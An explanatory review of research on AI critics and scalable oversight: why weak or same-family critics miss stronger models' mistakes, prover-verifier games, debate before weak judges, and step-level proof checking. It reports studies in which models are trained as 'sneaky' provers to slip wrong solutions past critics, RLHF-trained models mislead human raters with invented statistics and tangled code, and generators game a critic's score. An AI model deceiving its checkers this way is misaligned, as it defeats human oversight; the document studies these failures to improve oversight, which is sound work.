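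In an invented example, 75 of 100 wrong answers each have a 10% chance of passing a check, and the other 25 each have a 90% chance. The average is 30%. The last column shows what would happen if every wrong answer had a 30% chance.

| | Wrong answers left | Share caught by this check | Wrong answers left if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | | 100 |
| After one check | 30 | 70% | 30 |
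| After two checks | 21 | 30% | 9 |
| After three checks | 18 | 13% | 3 |

The critic is the same each time, but its detection rate falls from 70% to 13%. By the third check, nearly all the remaining wrong answers come from the group of 25.

Han works through a case in which half of the answers are right at the start, each check catches 70% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 95.3% of the accepted answers are right. Assuming that the checks were independent would give 99.8%, which understates the share of wrong answers by a factor of about 20. If a tenth of the wrong answers always pass, no number of checks can raise the share of accepted answers that are right above 91%.

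Those calculations assume that the critic never rejects a right answer. If it sometimes does, and is much more likely to reject some right answers than others, extra checks can eventually lower the share of right answers. In one such example, that share peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty. Han tested the model only on simulated data.

The same reasoning applies if the generator checks its own work first. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Lu and colleagues suggest that a second check by the same model adds little because the model has already removed the mistakes it can find. If other critics find the same mistakes easy to catch, the mistakes left for them will also be mostly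 hard ones.

Written self-checks can't be the main reason for the results of Zhou and colleagues, though, because their Qwen3 generators ran in a mode without long reasoning and critics still caught few of the generators' mistakes. Self-checks may matter more for later reasoning models, which often check their solutions many times before a critic reads them. A word like "wait" also shows only that the model paused, and it may not have checked anything useful.

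### Harder problems left over

The remaining explanation is a selection effect. A strong generator solves the easy problems, so most of its mistakes are on hard ones, which may also be hard for the critic. Its mistakes would then be harder to catch on average, even if they were no subtler than a weak generator's mistakes on the same problems.

Suppose a weak and a strong generator each attempt 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, again with invented numbers. The critic catches 80% of wrong solutions to easy problems and 40% of wrong solutions to hard ones, whichever model wrote them. The weak generator gets 60 easy and 90 hard problems wrong, and the critic catches 84 of its 150 mistakes, or 56%. The strong generator gets 5 easy and 50 hard problems wrong, and the critic catches 24 of its 55 mistakes, or 44%. Selection alone lowers the detection rate by 12 points, because a larger share of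 the strong generator's mistakes are on hard problems.

Problem difficulty could explain why stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch only if critics were worse at catching mistakes on hard problems. The ordinary critics that Zhou and colleagues tested were not consistently worse on them, even though more of the wrong solutions to easy problems in the pooled data came from weak generators, which should have made detection look better on those problems. Detection also still fell for stronger generators when the researchers matched the problems.

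The two critics that reasoned at length did catch more mistakes on easier problems, so selection could lower their detection rates when researchers compare generators on different problems. Many critics in use in 2026 also reason at length, so comparisons with them need matched problems even more than the original experiment did.

Matching also can't remove selection within a problem. If a problem has one difficult step and several routine ones, a weak generator may fail at any of them, while a strong generator will usually fail at the difficult one. In the primes problem, Llama-3.1-8B added up the cases incorrectly, while GPT-4o went wrong at the only case that is easy to overlook, which is also where a critic was most likely to slip. Selection within a problem is hard to tell apart from the loss of surface errors, because mistakes at routine steps are often easy to see.

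### Telling the explanations apart

A critic that can solve a problem does not always use that ability to judge someone else's solution, so the difficulty of the problems does not fully explain why critics miss mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that on the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both gave the right answer nearly every time, but their balanced accuracy as critics differed by about 10 percentage points.

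Critics from every model family caught fewer mistakes as the generators got stronger. Blind spots shared by a critic and a generator from the same family seem to explain only part of this drop, because using a critic from a different family only partly restores detection.

Nobody appears to have run the most direct test of the surface-error explanation, measuring detection separately for wrong solutions with and without surface errors. If surface errors are the whole cause, then within each group a critic should catch about the same share of every generator's mistakes. If detection still falls as generators get stronger in the group without surface errors, something else must also make strong generators' mistakes harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues could run this test on their existing data, because they counted surface errors and measured detection rates on the same solutions.

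Having the critic judge the same solutions several times would show whether it has a small chance of catching every mistake or no chance of catching most of them. A detection rate of 17% could mean either. If the critic had a 17% chance of catching each mistake, independently on each attempt, ten attempts would catch 84% of the mistakes at least once. If it could not detect 80% of the mistakes and caught the rest 85% of the time, one attempt would still catch 17%, but ten would catch only 20%.

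Han shows that two verdicts on each wrong answer are enough to estimate how strongly the verdicts are correlated, if the wrong answers come from the generator in question. When the paper appeared in July 2026, Han knew of no one who had measured this for a real generator and critic.

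## Does clearer writing help a critic or mislead it?

Clearer writing can either help a critic or mislead it. It makes mistakes easier to find if the critic checks the steps, but more convincing if it doesn't. The effect also depends heavily on how the model was trained, because a model trained to produce solutions that are easy to check writes differently from one trained to win approval.

Clear writing doesn't always mean that the generator is strong. A weak generator can write fluent nonsense, and a strong one can bury a correct argument under pages of false starts. To measure the effect of writing alone, a researcher could write a clear and an unclear version of the same solution, keep the mistakes identical, and compare a critic's verdicts on the two. Nobody appears to have run exactly that test. The closest experiments train models to write differently, which can also change the mistakes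 they make.

### Strong models do not always write clearly

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared the style of proofs by 13 leading models and two weak ones on 382 competition problems. They compared two models only on problems that both had solved correctly. To measure wordiness, they had another model shorten each proof as far as it could without changing the argument, then divided the original length by the shortened length. To measure simplicity, they had a critic, gpt-oss-120b, read two proofs of the same problem and choose the one that was easier to follow.

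| Model | Problems solved with a complete proof | Original length ÷ shortened length | Simplicity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1.46 | 1256 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1.93 | 1338 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1.43 | 1306 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 3.51 | 1169 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 2.78 | 1182 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41.1% | 1.98 | 1098 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 2.64 | 1215 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | not reported | 1324 |

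The three most accurate models did well on most measures of style, but accuracy otherwise predicted style poorly. Its rank correlation with wordiness, simplicity and reliance on heavy calculation was only between 0.2 and 0.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved twice as many problems as Qwen3.5-397B but wrote wordier proofs. Qwen3-8B solved very few problems, but its correct proofs were about as easy to follow as GPT-5.4's. The simplicity ratings were also close together. At the widest gap between leading models, 242 points, the critic preferred the higher-rated model's proof about 65% of the time.

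So a critic that finds one generator's solutions easier to read has learned little about which generator is stronger.

### Heimdall and the rewritten solutions

Messy writing by a strong model affected one of the best-known tests of a trained critic, *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025). Shi and Jin trained the critic by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the final-answer label and −1 otherwise. They left out problems that the generator always solved or always failed, since the critic could have learned to judge those by difficulty alone. The critic's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training.

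Heimdall's training solutions all came from one open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Shi and Jin then tested Heimdall on solutions from two stronger models, using problems from the 2025 AIME. It correctly judged 90.1% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 89.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which they describe as close to its accuracy on the original model's solutions.

Heimdall received a different kind of text from each generator, which weakens the evidence that strength makes no difference. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length and then writes a short summary, and the critic received only the summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions contained many reflections, in which the model reconsiders its own steps. Shi and Jin thought these might confuse the critic, so they had another language model summarise the solutions first. They give no accuracy for the original versions, so we don't know whether summarising helped.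 A summary might also omit or correct a faulty step.

The two figures are also overall accuracies, so they do not show how many wrong solutions Heimdall caught. If Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 85% of the problems, for example, Heimdall would score 89.9% by accepting every correct solution and catching only 33% of the wrong ones. It would get the same score by accepting 90% of the correct solutions and catching 89% of the wrong ones.

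Summaries can also be too short. Some of the summaries that Shi and Jin extracted from the reasoning model for their dataset reached the answer in a single sentence. Shi and Jin expected fuller explanations to make judging easier and suggested having another model write them, but they did not test this.

### Teaching a strong model to write for a weak critic

In July 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, which describes an experiment that trained a generator, called the prover, to write solutions that are easy to check. They used school arithmetic problems and two models from the GPT-4 family. In the main runs, the critic's original training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the generator's.

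They wanted two things from the pair. The generator should write correct solutions that the critic accepts, and the critic should reject wrong solutions even when a generator of the same kind is trying to fool it. The training went in rounds:

1. The generator writes solutions, and a program labels them by their final answers.
2. The critic trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, learning to score the right ones higher.
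3. The generator trains by reinforcement learning in two roles, which its instructions assign at random. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the critic scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the critic scores highly.
4. The researchers add the new solutions from both roles to the critic's training data. Both models then return to their original state, and the next round begins.

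The sneaky role trains the critic on convincing mistakes. A trick that works in one round is in the critic's training data for the next, so the generator has to find a new one.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a shorter account of the same work, shows how the errors in sneaky solutions changed between rounds. In its example problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky solution found Shawna's age correctly but then claimed that 5 × 9 = 36, an error a critic can see without reading the problem. By the third round, the sneaky solution calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but the first uses the father's multiple, 5, instead of Shawna's, 3. A critic can find that mistake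 only by comparing the solution with the problem.

The game also made it harder for the critic to score well just by recognising style. That shortcut works if helpful solutions are mostly right, sneaky ones are mostly wrong, and the two read differently. Late in the first round, a very small model could tell the two kinds of solution apart almost perfectly, but in the last round it did little better than guessing. Under a different reward rule, the two styles stayed distinct, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is why the critic did not steadily become harder to fool.

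### What happened to human readers, and to accuracy

The researchers then tested whether solutions written for a small critic were also easier for people to judge. They recruited 75 contractors, gave them 45 seconds per solution, and showed each contractor equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from every version of the generator. They dropped four contractors who did no better than chance, which left nearly 16,000 judgments.

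A generator trained only for correct answers became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. OpenAI reported that people made nearly twice as many errors judging its solutions as judging the original model's. So a large gain in strength made solutions harder to judge, even when there were equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

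The helpful generator avoided this. By the end of its training, people judged its solutions about as accurately as the original model's, although it solved more problems. But its own accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a generator trained for correct answers alone, a loss the paper calls a legibility tax.

The wrong solutions in this study were unintended mistakes by the helpful generator. In an earlier pilot, however, people became worse at judging sneaky solutions, which contained deliberate mistakes, as the rounds went on. This is weaker evidence because only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues themselves call the pilot potentially flawed.

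GPT-4's ratings of small portions of the sneaky solutions fit the same pattern. The average portion became sounder from round to round, while the worst portion stayed bad. One solution from a late round divides 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon of paint and gets 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875. It then rounds up to 4 gallons instead of 3, and every later step follows correctly from that number.

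The method needs a critic of suitable size. With a critic ten times smaller than the main critic, training became unstable and the generator filled its solutions with repetitive phrases about "useful concepts". With a critic as large as the generator, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

### Separating the solver from the writer

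Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model solve the problem in any way and having a second model turn the result into a readable proof. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) does this by keeping the solver fixed and training a translator model to rewrite its solutions in a form that a critic can check. Training was stable, and the text looked easier to check without any loss of accuracy. The researchers judged ease of checking from examples and left measurement with human readers to later work.

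They also suggest that the tax may have arisen because OpenAI's generator had no private space to reason before it wrote its solution, so it had to use the same text to work out the answer and explain it.

The translator has to be faithful, carrying over the solver's mistakes as well as its correct steps. If it hides a gap in the reasoning, the critic will approve an argument the solver never made. The training game has a solution in which the translator is both faithful and checkable, but nothing comparable constrained the model that summarised Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions for Heimdall.

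### Training for approval

The strongest evidence that writing can hide mistakes comes from human readers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that a second model predicts people will like. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

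After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. The table covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What earned reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Predicted human verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
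| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

This comes close to changing only the writing, because the questions are the same, the answers are wrong both times, and the model's strength has barely changed. But people's detection rate fell by 18 to 24 points. Reduced effort doesn't explain the drop, since people spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

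On the reading questions, the trained models wrote more coherently. An untrained model might start by defending answer A and end by defending answer B, which made its errors easier to notice. The trained models argued for one answer throughout, and when they invented evidence, it was more believable. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and a reader cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

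Training made the programs harder to read, whereas it made the arguments clearer. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people gave up on following the code and relied on a few tests of their own. The wrong programs often passed those tests, while the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first one. Both changes misled people. In both tasks, the reward depended on passing an easy check, and the models became better at passing it.

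Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is consistent with the OpenAI result, in which training for correct answers made solutions harder to judge, because the two studies made different comparisons. Wen and colleagues compared correctness with approval as a reward, while OpenAI compared a heavily trained model with the same model before that training. Both results suggest that the reward needs to include correctness, and OpenAI's also suggests that rewarding correctness alone does not keep the writing readable.

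When Kirchner and colleagues left out that label and rewarded the generator only for the critic's score, the generator's accuracy eventually fell below 20% as it learned to write wrong solutions that the critic scored highly. The critics became harder to exploit after training on these solutions, but the researchers found no sign that people could judge the solutions any better.

### Wrong proofs that look elegant

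Models also write attractive wrong proofs without being trained to deceive. When Petrov and colleagues reran their comparison with wrong solutions included, the five most accurate models' style ratings fell in 18 of 20 cases, while the other eight models' ratings rose in 26 of 32. The wrong solutions often looked simpler and shorter than correct ones, because a proof can be very brief if it skips the hard part. One model, Step-3.5-Flash, often gave wrong arguments in such general terms that there was little to object to.

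Asking for brevity had a similar effect. When the researchers pressed models to be as concise as possible, the share of problems with a correct and complete proof fell by a median of 10.9 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by 31.7. Models left out important steps or asserted them without proof. A milder request lowered the share by a median of 5.5 points.

Critics tend to accept solutions with such gaps. Petrov and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to decide whether each solution was complete, and compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's on 200 solutions. They read the 17 cases on which the two disagreed and judged gpt-oss-120b wrong in 13. In ten of those, it had accepted a solution that left out an important step. Most of the ten used a method that could plausibly have led to a full proof, so the critic may have given credit for the method despite the missing step. The true number of errors could be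 higher, since nobody read the solutions on which the two critics agreed.

Few studies have directly tested critics on well-written false proofs. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes two relevant benchmarks. BrokenMath (2025) gave models false theorems to prove, and the best model still produced a confident "proof" about 29% of the time. This result does not show how often critics accept such proofs. QEDBench (2026) did test model judges, and they gave near-perfect scores to some demonstrably false derivations, but these cases do not show how common the failure is.

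Koren also tried three ways of having Claude Opus 4.8 work on one problem in economic theory. A single pass with no outside check produced the most finished-looking document. A group of agents with a reviewer produced the least finished-looking one, which was full of warnings about unproven claims. In the third setup, a second model looked for errors and found three false claims, including one about balancing a budget that a single confident pass would have left in. This is one problem with one operator, and Koren warns that the mathematics is unverified. Still, it shows how honest warnings can make better-checked work look worse, so a critic that penalises visible doubt would prefer the unchecked version.

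### Readable steps do not show which steps mattered

There is also a limit to what a critic can learn from even the clearest text. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) asked whether critics can tell which steps in a model's reasoning led to its answer.

They stopped the reasoning after each step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. A step counted as consequential if it changed that probability by more than ten percentage points. In one geometry solution, two steps began by suggesting that there might be an error. One changed nothing, while the other found a wrong sign in a point's position and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

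Fewer than 2% of steps were consequential in the main test, and critics without special training were poor at finding them. Trained critics did better, but mainly on solutions with wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked as most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with 8% to 16% in right ones. Because of random variation in the measurements, even a perfect critic would have scored only about 61% and 72%, respectively. Part of the difference between wrong and right solutions may be that the model often settled on its wrong answer in the line that stated it, and a critic can easily learn to pick that line.

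These figures measure how much each step affected the model's answer, not whether the step is valid. A step can be essential to the logic and still leave the answer's probability unchanged, because the model would have reached the same answer whatever it wrote there. A critic can therefore judge a proof correctly without knowing which steps affected the answer. But a critic that approves a clear proof after checking the written argument has not checked how the model produced the answer.

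### When clarity exposes a mistake and when it hides one

A simple model shows how clear writing can have opposite effects. Let c be the share of wrong solutions that the critic checks properly, q its chance of catching the mistake when it does, and i its chance of rejecting a wrong solution on general impression when it doesn't. Then

detection rate = c × q + (1 − c) × i.

Clear writing tends to raise c, because it makes checking easier, and to lower i, because the solution makes a better impression. In these invented examples, the last two columns differ only in how thorough the critic is.

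| | Messy solutions | Clear solutions, hasty critic | Clear solutions, thorough critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked properly (c) | 30% | 40% | 90% |
| Mistakes caught when checked (q) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Rejected on impression otherwise (i) | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 59% | 38% | 73% |

When a solution is correct, both effects favor acceptance. The critic finishes more checks that confirm the solution, and a good impression leads it to accept what it hasn't checked. Clearer writing should therefore raise the acceptance rate for both critics, while the detection rate could rise or fall. A hasty critic would show the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found with stronger generators. But those generators also made fewer surface errors, so better writing may not be the cause.

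The evidence suggests that clear writing exposes a mistake when the solution states the faulty step in a form the critic can test. Shi and Jin give the example of a problem in which a rabbit hops at random, one unit at a time, on a board whose top edge is at height 5. The problem asks for the probability that the rabbit leaves by the top or bottom. The solution gives an equation for the rabbit's chances from (2, 3), in which a hop up to (2, 4) counts as certain success. The critic, Heimdall, detected that (2, 4) is not on the edge. A vaguer solution would not have included an equation for it to check.

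Clearer writing does not help a critic find a faulty step or assumption that the text leaves out, and may make the gap harder to notice. Shi and Jin also had Heimdall judge ten olympiad proofs, eight of them wrong, and it found problems in seven of the eight. They report that it can miss an assumption that the proof relies on but never states.

Some checks depend much less on the writing. Besides following the argument step by step, Heimdall sometimes tested a conclusion against the problem's conditions, for example by substituting values into a formula. A wrong formula fails that test however well the solution presents it. When no such test exists, as in many proofs, the critic has to rely on the text, so it matters more whether the generator learned to write for a critic that checks or for a reader in a hurry.

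## Can a weaker critic still check a stronger model?

A weaker critic can check a stronger model when the task is small, such as checking one alleged mistake, one step of a proof, or a calculation that settles the answer. When the critic judges whole solutions unaided, it helps least when the generator is strongest.

### Choosing among sampled answers

A critic that misses some mistakes can still improve a system's answers if the system keeps only the solutions the critic accepts. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o as the critic. On 181 mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma2-9B, a model a third of its size. Filtering out the solutions GPT-4o rejected reduced the difference to 2.5 points.

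That was one of the better results. Across all the problems in a subject, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak generator and a strong one.

Filtering with a critic narrows the gap between a weak and a strong generator, partly because the critic rejects a smaller share of the strong generator's wrong solutions. Suppose two generators are right 70% and 80% of the time, and a critic accepts 90% of the correct solutions from each. If it also rejects 60% of the wrong solutions from each, the accepted solutions are right 84% and 90% of the time, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. If it instead rejects only 40% of the stronger generator's wrong solutions, that generator's accepted solutions are right 86% of the time, and the gap shrinks to about 2 points.

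Filtering helped most with generators of weak to medium strength. GPT-4o caught many of their mistakes and still accepted most of their correct solutions.

Even a better critic helped little with the strongest generators. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a much smaller critic, Qwen2.5-7B, and the gap between them narrowed as the generators got stronger, because both missed more mistakes. Filtering a strong generator's solutions gained about 10 points at best. The gap was also small on the easiest problems, where even the smaller critic recognised correct solutions, and on the hardest, where neither judged well. A weak critic can therefore replace a strong one in these cases, but mainly because the strong one adds little. Neither critic was trained to reason at length, and the gap may be larger between newer critics.

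### Passing doubtful answers to a better check

A weak critic can also decide which answers need a more expensive check, such as a human reader or a test run. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out the best policy for a critic that scores each answer between 0 and 1. They first assume that the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. The best policy then has two thresholds. The system rejects answers below the lower one, accepts answers above the upper one, and sends the rest to the expensive check.

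The thresholds depend on the penalty assigned to each outcome. Suppose the penalty is 1 for running an expensive check, 10 for accepting a wrong answer, and 5 for rejecting a right one. Accepting an answer with score W has an expected penalty of 10 × (1 − W), which is lower than the penalty for checking when W is above 0.9. Rejecting it has an expected penalty of 5 × W, which is lower than the penalty for checking when W is below 0.2.

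Besides being calibrated, a useful critic often gives scores close to 0 or 1, a property the paper calls sharpness. If 75% of answers are right, a critic that scores every answer 0.75 is perfectly calibrated, but with these costs it would send every answer to the expensive check.

Changing the generator can make the critic's scores too low or too high. A stronger generator is right more often, so an answer with a given score is more likely to be correct, but its mistakes also look more like correct work. Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that adapts to such changes. It sends a few confidently scored answers, chosen at random, to the resource-intensive check and moves the thresholds when the critic turns out to be wrong. This keeps both kinds of error close to chosen limits without assuming anything about the generator or the critic. But the algorithm needs that check to be reliable,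 and a reliable check may not exist for the hardest work.

### Is criticising easier than answering?

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to compare models when nobody can check a whole answer. An answer counts as correct until another model proves that it contains a specific mistake. A person who can't confirm a fifty-page proof may still be able to check a counterexample to one of its claims.

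Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, wrote questions with answers in 44 areas of mathematics and then answered one another's questions. The model that wrote a question accepted or objected to each answer. The two models could debate an objection for up to five turns, and the other models voted on it. If the vote was not unanimous, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided.

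The researchers then treated the judgments of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as correct. GPT-5.4 judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers correct but agreed with 95% of its critiques. The researchers conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. This seems to contradict the evidence that critics miss most of strong generators' mistakes.

From the published figures, the two results appear to measure different things. F1 depends on how the agreed verdicts divide between "right" and "wrong". If a is the rate of agreement and every agreed verdict belongs to the class F1 counts as positive, then F1 = 2a / (1 + a), which is the value in the last column.

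| Critic | Own answers correct | Agreement on critiques | Reported F1 | F1 if all agreed verdicts were of one kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 98.9% | 93.9% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 97.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 96.3% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96.7% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.5% | 91.9% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 39.1% | 88.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
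| Phi-4 | 31.5% | 92.4% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.7% | 95.3% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The last two columns are almost identical, so nearly all the agreed verdicts were of one kind. But the question writers accepted 1,201 answers and objected to 618, so a count of all verdicts should have included many of both. The figures therefore probably cover only objections. If so, they show that a critic is usually right when it objects, but they don't cover the mistakes it missed, so a critic that objected only to glaring errors would score just as well.

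Base rates also inflate agreement in the rest of the study. The panel of models upheld 566 objections, rejected 10, and passed 44 on to people. A judge that upheld every objection would have matched 98% of the panel's unanimous decisions. Marro and colleagues also report that the ranking of models hardly changed when weak models replaced the human adjudicators. But people decided only 44 disputes over answers, while the ranking used 1,897 outcomes.

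The judges' instructions also favoured the critic, because they treated a concession by the answerer as confirmation of the objection. A weak model that gave in to a false objection would therefore lose. In one debate, the answerer conceded that it had confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator, the trace norm and the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. Five judges upheld the objection, while GPT-3.5 called it valid in its explanation but voted for the answerer.

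Another test can reveal some missed errors. If two models gave incompatible answers to the same question and both answers survived critique, at least one mistake went undetected. GPT-5.4 found 160 such pairs among 3,779, or 4.2%. The share was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs involving GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs among the four strongest models.

Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer mistakes survive as models improve. But the strongest models made few mistakes here, since GPT-5.4 judged about 97% to 99% of their answers correct. Two models that made the same mistake would also count as compatible. The test therefore can't show how often critics catch a strong model's mistakes.

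### Debate in front of a weak judge

An objection could still help a weak model that would not have found the mistake itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this. A strong model, the generator, answers a problem. The same model then acts as the critic and agrees or disagrees with the answer, and a weaker model, the judge, gives the verdict.

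Neither debater has to defend a position it believes is wrong, and neither can change sides. They give two rounds of speeches, and in each round neither sees the other's speech before giving its own. The judge reads the problem, the answer and the whole debate. For comparison, the judge also gives verdicts on the answer alone, and on the answer followed by speeches in which the generator defends it.

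The problems were 976 programming tasks, graded by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Each of the last three columns gives the judge's acceptance rate and then its detection rate, calculated from the paper's error counts.

| Strong model and judge | Share each solves alone | Answer only | With the generator's defence | With a debate |
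|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | 73.7%, 65.2% | 94%, 36% | 95%, 39% | 95%, 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5%, 12.5% | 83%, 64% | 99%, 51% | 100%, 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5%, 28.8% | 65%, 60% | 96%, 30% | 99%, 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (programs) | 67.7%, 59.0% | 95%, 60% | 93%, 58% | 95%, 58% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (programs) | 65.2%, 52.0% | 79%, 68% | 84%, 62% | 88%, 57% |

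The first three judges clearly did better with debate than when they heard only the generator's defence. Their macro-F1, an average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, rose by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points. For the other two judges, the change was too small to distinguish from chance, although the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points.

The generator's defence on its own could make a critic much worse at rejecting wrong answers. Opus 4.5 rejected 60% of wrong puzzle answers when it saw only the answer, but 30% after it read the generator's speeches. With a debate, it still rejected slightly fewer wrong answers than it did unaided, and its overall improvement came from accepting far more right ones.

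Elasky and colleagues found that, unlike the failed pairs, the successful ones had a critic that was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checked the critic's objection instead of just repeating it.

In one programming task, the program had to build a tree (a branching structure of nodes) whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program also tried to build trees for smaller totals. Without the critic, the judge traced the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out this minimum, the judge worked through a three-node case that neither debater had tried and rejected the program.

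On another task, the judge gpt-oss-20B had the same kind of help but still accepted a wrong program with 99% confidence. The critic named an input, 0, for which the program printed 4 instead of 1. The judge replied with a table that wrongly showed the program treating 0 as a special case. In a sample of this judge's correct verdicts, the share that involved real checking fell from 82% without a critic to 31% in the debates. Another model labeled the verdicts, and no human checked the labels.

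The successful judges ended up about as accurate as their critics. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the critic, agreed with 22% of the wrong puzzle answers, and its judge accepted the same share. The critic for Opus 4.5 agreed with 51%, and its judge accepted 47%. So debate lets a weak judge use the strong model's ability to check answers, but the judge also picks up the strong model's errors. This depends on the critic trying to be accurate, and the experiment had no critic that set out to mislead.

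Debate's advantage over the generator's defence fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 when the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the stronger 122-billion one. A simpler prompt for the original judge also cut the advantage, to 7.3 points, so part of the 14.0 points came from instructions that made the unaided judge worse.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers left out the later speeches, the three successful judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Leaving them out also cut the estimated cost per puzzle for the Claude pair from $1.55 to $0.76.

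The study does not cover math problems with a single final answer, partly because a correct answer can hide flaws in the solution. In a trial debate about sequences, the generator claimed without proof that a straight-line sequence was the best possible. The critic accepted the claim and the final number was right, so the exchange was labeled a success even though nobody had checked the decisive step.

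### Advice in place of a verdict

A weak critic can also advise the generator and leave the final answer to it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model comments, and the strong model revises its answer. The comment may be as general as a suggestion to check a boundary case.

Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% of 60 AIME problems on its own. With comments from Qwen3-1.7B, the larger Qwen3-8B improved from 71.7% to 75%, a difference of two problems that could easily be chance. With comments from a model about a quarter of its size, Phi-4 gained 1.5 points on graduate science questions and 10.5 points on a test of following instructions.

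Jin and colleagues compared revising an answer after a comment with drawing new answers, but not with revising without a comment. Some of the gain may therefore come from revising at all, whatever the weak model wrote. The comment's content did matter to some extent, since most of the benefit on the science questions disappeared when they deliberately reused a comment that had turned a right answer wrong.

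### Checking research proofs step by step

In research mathematics, breaking the work into smaller pieces makes a critic stricter. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested critics on 21 model-written proofs from FirstProof, a challenge with research-level problems. Experts had found 11 valid, apart from small omissions, and 10 fatally flawed.

Sun's method makes the critic write out each step in more detail and list what comes from earlier in the proof, which outside results the step uses, and what is routine background. The critic can mark a step as verified only if every outside result has a proof or an exact citation. To mark a step as flawed, it must name a specific error and then confirm it on a second look. It accepts a proof only when every step is verified, and rejects it if five rounds pass without progress.

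The table shows averages over three runs. A critic got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it also located a faulty step.

| Method | Flawed proofs missed (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) | Judged correctly (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof with strict instructions | 2 | 3.67 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 1 | 2 | 18 |
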